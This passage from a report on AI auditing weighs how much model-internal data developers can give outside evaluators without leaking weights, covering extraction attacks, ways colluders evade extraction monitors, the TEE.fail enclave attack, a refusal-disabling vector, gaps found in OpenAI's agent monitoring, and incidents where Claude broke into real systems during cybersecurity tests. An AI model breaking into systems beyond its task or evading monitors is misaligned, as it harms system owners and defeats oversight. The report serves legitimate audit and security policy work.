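The measures give different results for the layer summaries. The 17% figure would be realistic if the auditor had written the code that produced the summaries and hidden weights in them. If the developer's code produced the summaries, the auditor would get equations that pass through many nonlinear steps, which least squares can't solve. The risk therefore depends on who controls the code as well as on how much data leaves the server.

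Any of these percentages can mislead if outsiders already know part of the model. Suppose the developer made its model by retraining a public one with an adapter of 40 million numbers. Only the adapter is then secret, and the layer summaries contain twice as many numbers as it does. The developer should compare the disclosure with what outsiders don't already know, which may be much less than the whole model.

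Counting bits also ignores how valuable the information is. A vector that switches off refusals takes up only about 66,000 bits, fewer than the probe scores. The counts also don't measure how easily someone could make a functional copy. Khilar's weaker student made its largest gain from 10,000 examples, which is also the number of replies in this audit, although its training answers came from existing datasets, not a live model.

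### Rounding, noise and projections

Rounding activations from 16 bits to 4 would remove three-quarters of the bits but leave the number of equations unchanged, and the rounding errors would still average out over a long audit.

Noise has the same weakness unless the developer decides in advance how many readings the auditor will get and adds enough noise to cover all of them. Zhang and colleagues found that under a fixed privacy budget, the extra noise cancels or outweighs the benefit of repetition, depending on how the agency adds up the privacy losses.

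Noise is less useful against someone who wants a functional copy. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) proves that, for one copying strategy, randomly changing some answers increases the number of queries needed by only a logarithmic factor.

Random projections reduce the number of equations by replacing each hidden state with a few randomly weighted sums of its values, such as 64 sums for 4,096 values. As with any weighted sums, the protection lasts only if the developer uses the same sums every time.

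Such sums are enough for some kinds of audit. Rinberg and colleagues describe Activation-DiFR, which uses them to turn activations into short fingerprints. With fingerprints from as few as two tokens, an auditor can detect that a provider is running a version of the model with its weights rounded to 4 bits. The auditor could therefore check which model was answering, but the fingerprints would lose much of the detail that a sparse autoencoder needs.

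### Charging for information

A limit on the number of queries counts harmless and revealing queries equally. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) proposed requiring users to do more computation for queries that reveal more. They measure how much a query reveals using a method from differential privacy.

The provider first trains 50 to 250 "teacher" models, each on a different part of its training data. The teachers vote on the answer to every query, and the provider gives the query a score based on the vote. The score is low if nearly all the teachers agree, because the answer then depends little on any one part of the data, and high if they are divided. Before users can read an answer, their computers must solve a puzzle, which gets harder as their total score rises above that of a typical customer.

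Dziedzic and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers. These are some of the results for one that recognizes ten kinds of object:

| Who sends the queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of a copy trained on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 65.7% |
| Copier with images from another dataset | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 6.6 hours | 64.0% |
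| Copier with suitable images and a better training method | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |

The method worked well against a copier who used unsuitable images, but it barely hindered the copier who made the best model. In an audit, it could hinder auditors more than copiers. Auditors deliberately ask strange questions, on which the teachers would probably disagree, while a copier who sent ordinary programming tasks would look like a customer. The method also measures what the answers reveal about the training data rather than the weights, and training dozens of teachers would be far too expensive for a frontier language model.

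The bookkeeping is easier to apply to audits. The provider keeps a running total for each user and adds an estimate of how much each query reveals. A developer could do the same for auditors, measuring each disclosure in bits or Fisher information and deducting it from an agreed allowance instead of setting puzzles.

### What extraction monitors can see

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that approximate weights can leak through an interface over time. It calls for ways to detect extraction, along with query rate limits or access rules, if the threat proves plausible.

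*Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) had proposed such detection years earlier, using a monitor for decision trees, which are models that sort cases through a series of simple tests. The monitor trains a separate tree on each user's queries and the model's answers. It then compares the two trees on a set of test cases and warns the owner when the new tree's accuracy gets too close to the original's.

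The monitor can also pool the queries of several users to see what they could learn together. Checking every group soon becomes impossible, since there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 users from 1,000. Kesarwani and colleagues therefore build a group one user at a time, each time adding the user who contributes most. With ten auditors there are only 1,023 groups, so a developer could check them all.

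Monitoring a crowd of customers is much harder. Khilar tested monitors on real chatbot conversations, hiding 50 colluding accounts among ordinary ones. In weeks of data not used to design the monitors, three monitors caught simple campaigns 86% to 100% of the time. When the colluders mixed in natural prompts, only one of the three still worked, catching them in 50% to 96% of weeks. No monitor was both reliable and sensitive when colluders made up 2.5% or less of accounts.

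The monitors also couldn't distinguish copying from evaluation. When Khilar simulated harmless groups running a standard maths test from three or ten accounts, one monitor raised a false alarm in about 80% of weeks. The detectors Liu and colleagues tested, by contrast, mostly missed copiers who used natural-looking queries.

Developers know who their auditors are, so they need an accurate record of what each has received rather than a way to identify them. In Khilar's results, the monitors learned what was normal from earlier weeks, so they came to classify a campaign as normal if it grew slowly enough. The best monitor's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%. A developer that judged each year's requests by the previous year's could make the same mistake, so it should fix the limit in advance.

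### One allowance for all auditors

Auditors may share data, change employers or suffer a break-in, so it is safest to assume that anything one auditor receives may eventually reach all of them. The developer should therefore keep a single running total of the internals it has disclosed for each model, rather than a separate total for each auditor.

Counts of bits and equations are easy to track across several audits, because the total can't exceed the sum of the separate counts. Six audits with layer summaries would disclose more bits than the compressed LLaMA 7B contains. The results of trial extractions can't be added this way, because two audits might each be harmless alone but revealing together, as the breweries' totals were. The developer would have to repeat the trial on the combined data.

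Suppose the developer lets all auditors together receive data equal to 1% of the compressed model's size, not counting the text of the replies. That is 77 million bits, enough for 770 audits with probe scores but only 6% of a single audit with layer summaries. The mathematics doesn't determine whether the limit should be 0.1%, 1% or 5%. The developer has to decide how much risk to accept, as the Census Bureau did when it chose ε.

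The total should carry over when the developer fine-tunes a model into a new version, because most of the weights may hardly change. It could reset when the developer trains a new model from scratch. Rinberg and colleagues add that if a leak takes months or years, the stolen model may no longer be valuable by the time the leak is complete. That might justify a larger allowance for older models, but not for a model with dangerous abilities, which could still do harm after better models have appeared.

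## Letting auditors work on internals that stay with the developer

An allowance applies only to what leaves the developer's servers, so auditors can examine far more if the internals stay there. Statistical agencies work this way when published tables can't answer a researcher's question. They let approved researchers use the real records in a secure setting and check anything the researchers want to take away.

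### Research centres for confidential records

The US Census Bureau and its partners run a network of such places, the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. A researcher proposes a project, and the agencies that own the records decide whether to approve it. The researcher must then pass a background check and swear to protect the records for life. Breaking the oath carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, the same penalties Bureau staff face. The researcher usually works at a terminal in a locked room, while the records stay on the Bureau's servers. Bureau staff check every table and estimate before the researcher can take it out.

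Approval and the background check can take many months, and a researcher who later wants one more table has to wait for another check.

British statisticians summarized safeguards of this kind as the Five Safes. Each has a counterpart in a model audit:

| Safeguard | In a research centre | In a model audit |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | An approved research question | An agreed audit plan |
| Safe people | Sworn researchers | Vetted auditors without conflicts of interest |
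| Safe settings | A locked room, with the records on the agency's servers | The developer's offices or servers, or a secure enclave |
| Safe data | Records without names | Internals computed from text that contains no customers' secrets |
| Safe outputs | Results that staff have checked | Results of an agreed form, size and precision |

Output checks can fail for the same reason that checks on published tables do. If one project reports a total for a group of firms and another reports the total for the same group minus one firm, each total may pass its own check, but subtracting one from the other reveals that firm's figure.

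Rounding helps a little. The Bureau generally allows no more than four significant digits in an estimate. The same rule would shorten 0.870213, the earlier example of a score with a weight hidden in it, to 0.8702, which would still reveal two of the four hidden digits.

A locked room suits models better than census records in one respect, because a researcher can memorize a neighbour's income but not 7 billion weights. Auditors can still remember ideas, such as an unusual training method, and Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who review several companies might unintentionally pass them on.

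### The developer's offices and servers

Auditors can work on a model without taking it away in at least four ways:

| Arrangement | What the auditor sees | What the developer sees | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work at the developer's offices | Documents, staff and internal tools | Nearly everything the auditor does | That the developer shows the relevant material |
| Remote use of the developer's servers | Whatever the interface returns | Every prompt and command | That the right model is running, unaltered |
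| Secure enclave | Approved results | Approved code, but not the auditor's prompts | The chip makers, the host and the software |
| Zero-knowledge proof | An answer and a proof that it is correct | The auditor's prompts | The mathematics, and that the tested model is the one in use |

On-site work mainly takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues list protections that other industries already use, including temporary accounts that expire automatically, document review rooms and visitor escorts. A developer can log what auditors open on its machines, but the auditors have no record of what it withheld.

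If the work stays on the developer's servers, thieves also gain less by breaking into an evaluator's systems. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key it used to run public models in March 2026. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by accident. METR believes neither group obtained anything sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

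The developer still has to stop its own servers from sending out too much. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) recommends physical limits on how fast data can leave the networks that hold the weights. These limits work best for very large models. If a thief could compress a model with a trillion weights as tightly as Brown and colleagues compressed their small one, it would take up 144 gigabytes. Under a limit of one gigabyte a day, copying it would take nearly five months. The same limit would let a large automated audit export all its text in a day, but it would also let a thief copy a compressed LLaMA 7B in that time.

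### Secure enclaves

If an audit runs on the developer's servers, the developer can read the auditor's test questions and might later train on them, even by accident. A secure enclave is meant to hide the questions from the developer and the weights from the auditor.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an enclave works. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into a chip, which uses them to sign statements about itself. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. It also signs a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the software the enclave is running. Both sides compare this fingerprint with the one they expect, a step called attestation. The developer uploads the weights and the auditor uploads the questions only after the fingerprints match. The enclave runs code that both have approved, releases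 the result and shuts down. Whoever started the enclave can switch it off but has no other special powers.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first trial, in 2024. The non-profit OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) to test GPT-2, a small public model, on five rows of a biology dataset, using both as stand-ins for real secrets. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. The computation took just over a minute, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. The evaluators could see the model's whole architecture, which a company would usually want to hide.

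*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial with real secrets, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2026. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unused questions from the industry group MLCommons, about subjects such as weapons and self-harm, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it on questions of its own. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the answers.

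Trask and colleagues acknowledge three gaps in the trial. Outsiders couldn't inspect all of Google's code, because some of it was proprietary. They also couldn't rebuild the operating system to check that it matched its published source. And Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker conspire against them, but here Google was the cloud company, the developer and part of the verification system. The trial is therefore good evidence that enclaves can stop test questions from leaking into training by accident, but weaker evidence that they would stop a developer determined to cheat.

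Enclaves are also vulnerable to physical attacks. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue published TEE.fail, an attack that reads the data passing between a server's processor and its memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. They extracted signing keys from Intel machines, and someone with such a key can make an unprotected computer look like an enclave. The attack requires opening the server, which whoever hosts the enclave can do. A developer hosting it could read the auditor's questions, while an outside company hosting it could read the weights.

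### What an enclave costs

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system that also lets the public check audit results. The developer sends its weights and the auditor sends its tests, both encrypted, to an enclave, which runs the audit and produces a single overall result. The enclave signs a statement that ties this result to fingerprints of the model, the audit code and the test data, and publishes it in a log. A customer can later verify that the model they are using is the one that was audited.

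The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, with its weights rounded to 4 bits, in an enclave on an ordinary processor:

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Processor with enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Processor without enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Graphics chip without enclave, weights at 16 bits | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave roughly doubled the cost, mainly because it needed a larger machine. Running the model on a CPU instead of a graphics chip (GPU) raised the cost far more, by a factor of 21.7 without enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues give that figure as the overhead, but with the enclave the cost was about 48 times that of the GPU setup. An audit of 500,000 replies of 500 tokens each would cost $14,500 instead of $300, and on a single machine it would take more than four years instead of two weeks.

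Enclaves on GPUs should add much less computing overhead. Trask and colleagues put it below 5%, but they cite NVIDIA for this and didn't measure it in the Gemini trial. That trial used a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each would fill 25 such chips, with no room left for calculations. Enclaves would then have to work across many chips, and according to the account of the 2024 trial, the timing of messages between chips might reveal details of the model.

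Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit in enclaves from several hardware makers, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. This makes the result more trustworthy but the secrets less safe, because a thief needs to break only one enclave.

All these trials returned text or test scores. An enclave could also compute hidden states, apply a lie detector and release only the detector's score, without either side seeing the other's secrets. But an informative result can still do harm once it leaves the enclave. In Trask and colleagues' design, each side can hide parts of its code if software confirms that those parts use only approved operations, which can't send data out. This stops the developer's hidden code from copying the test questions out, but an auditor could still hide weights in an approved result, so the developer has to limit what the enclave releases.

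### Zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics instead of the trust in a chip that enclaves require. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short string of characters that fixes the weights without revealing them. The auditor sends a prompt, and the developer runs the model and returns the answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it. The auditor can check the proof quickly without seeing the weights.

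The proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement it proves, but the statement may reveal a lot. For example, if a developer proved what a secret hidden unit outputs for enough known hidden states, the auditor could solve for the unit's weights. A proof that a lie detector flagged 12% of replies would be much safer. Unlike an enclave, the basic method lets the developer read the auditor's prompts. The auditor still needs a way to confirm that the committed model is the one customers use.

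Schnabl and colleagues describe proofs of this kind as orders of magnitude slower than enclaves. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) proving one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, proving 500,000 replies would take one machine 14 years. For now, the method is more realistic for a few disputed replies than for a whole audit.

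### What evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

Most real evaluations have relied on contracts and trust instead of these techniques. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The UK institute was the only non-American body that Anthropic allowed to judge the safety of Claude Mythos, according to the think tank CEPA, and it published its evaluation within a week.

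METR's access is the best documented. When it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk assessment in 2025, METR received the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. Its pilot at four companies in early 2026 covered one month. METR says the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted.

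Access to information the public didn't have affected METR's judgement. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of later evidence, such as its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

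In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a different claim for METR. The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review, though it did neither. They thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models had limited abilities, but they judged the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence. Examples that appeared only in the internal report made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

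METR's closest access overlapped with that review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, working the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) adds that Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. Anthropic had no veto over their risk analysis.

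Anthropic had the right to redact any information that wasn't public, and used it heavily. METR was allowed to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on it. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Readers can therefore see what kind of evidence is missing but can't judge how METR interpreted it, which matters because METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

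METR also used the same access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

OpenAI allowed a narrower but more practical test. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for gaps in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and found several. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its live systems, but METR hasn't verified this, according to a related Bot Mutiny article.

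It is less clear how often outsiders work with a model's internals. Trask and colleagues write that many evaluators get direct access to weights for high-stakes tests such as reading activations, but they name no examples and add that this access tends to go to people who work as employees. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had found no outside evaluator with full internal access to a closed model. Deep access to a company doesn't have to include activations or gradients. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and its main estimate came from interviews, test scores and usage data.

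### Who controls the room

An auditor who works inside a company depends on it for access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, that METR is understaffed, and that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. METR itself had disclosed those ties, along with the fact that it shared a research centre with some AI company staff.

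The eleven weeks at Anthropic support part of this criticism. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to a member of the team, who declined it. METR said a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, but it acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions.

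Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI, so auditors have no standard against which they could simply verify a company's claims. Even with better rules on conflicts of interest, keeping the evidence private means that the public has to accept the auditor's judgement and other researchers can't use the case to develop better standards.

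Outside scrutiny can still be useful when the developer controls it. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, the company noticed a set that its search had missed and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

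Embedded evaluators can follow an unexpected lead, such as a set of missing transcripts, but can't always show the public what they found. An enclave can produce a result that anyone can verify, but only for a test that both sides agreed on beforehand. The developer can refuse either arrangement unless a law or contract prevents it.

### What the rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice says signatories should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't define the word in practical terms. Access may follow best practice, the state of the art or "more innovative processes". Charnock and colleagues match these standards to their three access levels. On their reading, the highest standard includes access to activations and gradients, and black-box access for at least 20 business days would meet the lowest. The evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had roughly a quarter of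 that time or less.

The Code is voluntary, but the European Commission plans to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow it, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The AI Act itself gives the Commission, acting through its AI Office, stronger powers. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't name activations or gradients, so a company might dispute a request for them.

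The United States has no equivalent federal law. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would require developers of the most powerful models to join a Department of Energy testing programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. *US Federal* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) describes the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would require third-party audits and override some state laws.

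Mandatory testing would answer Gyges's objection that a company can withdraw access, but not necessarily Cotra's, since government evaluators might also have to keep much of their evidence secret.
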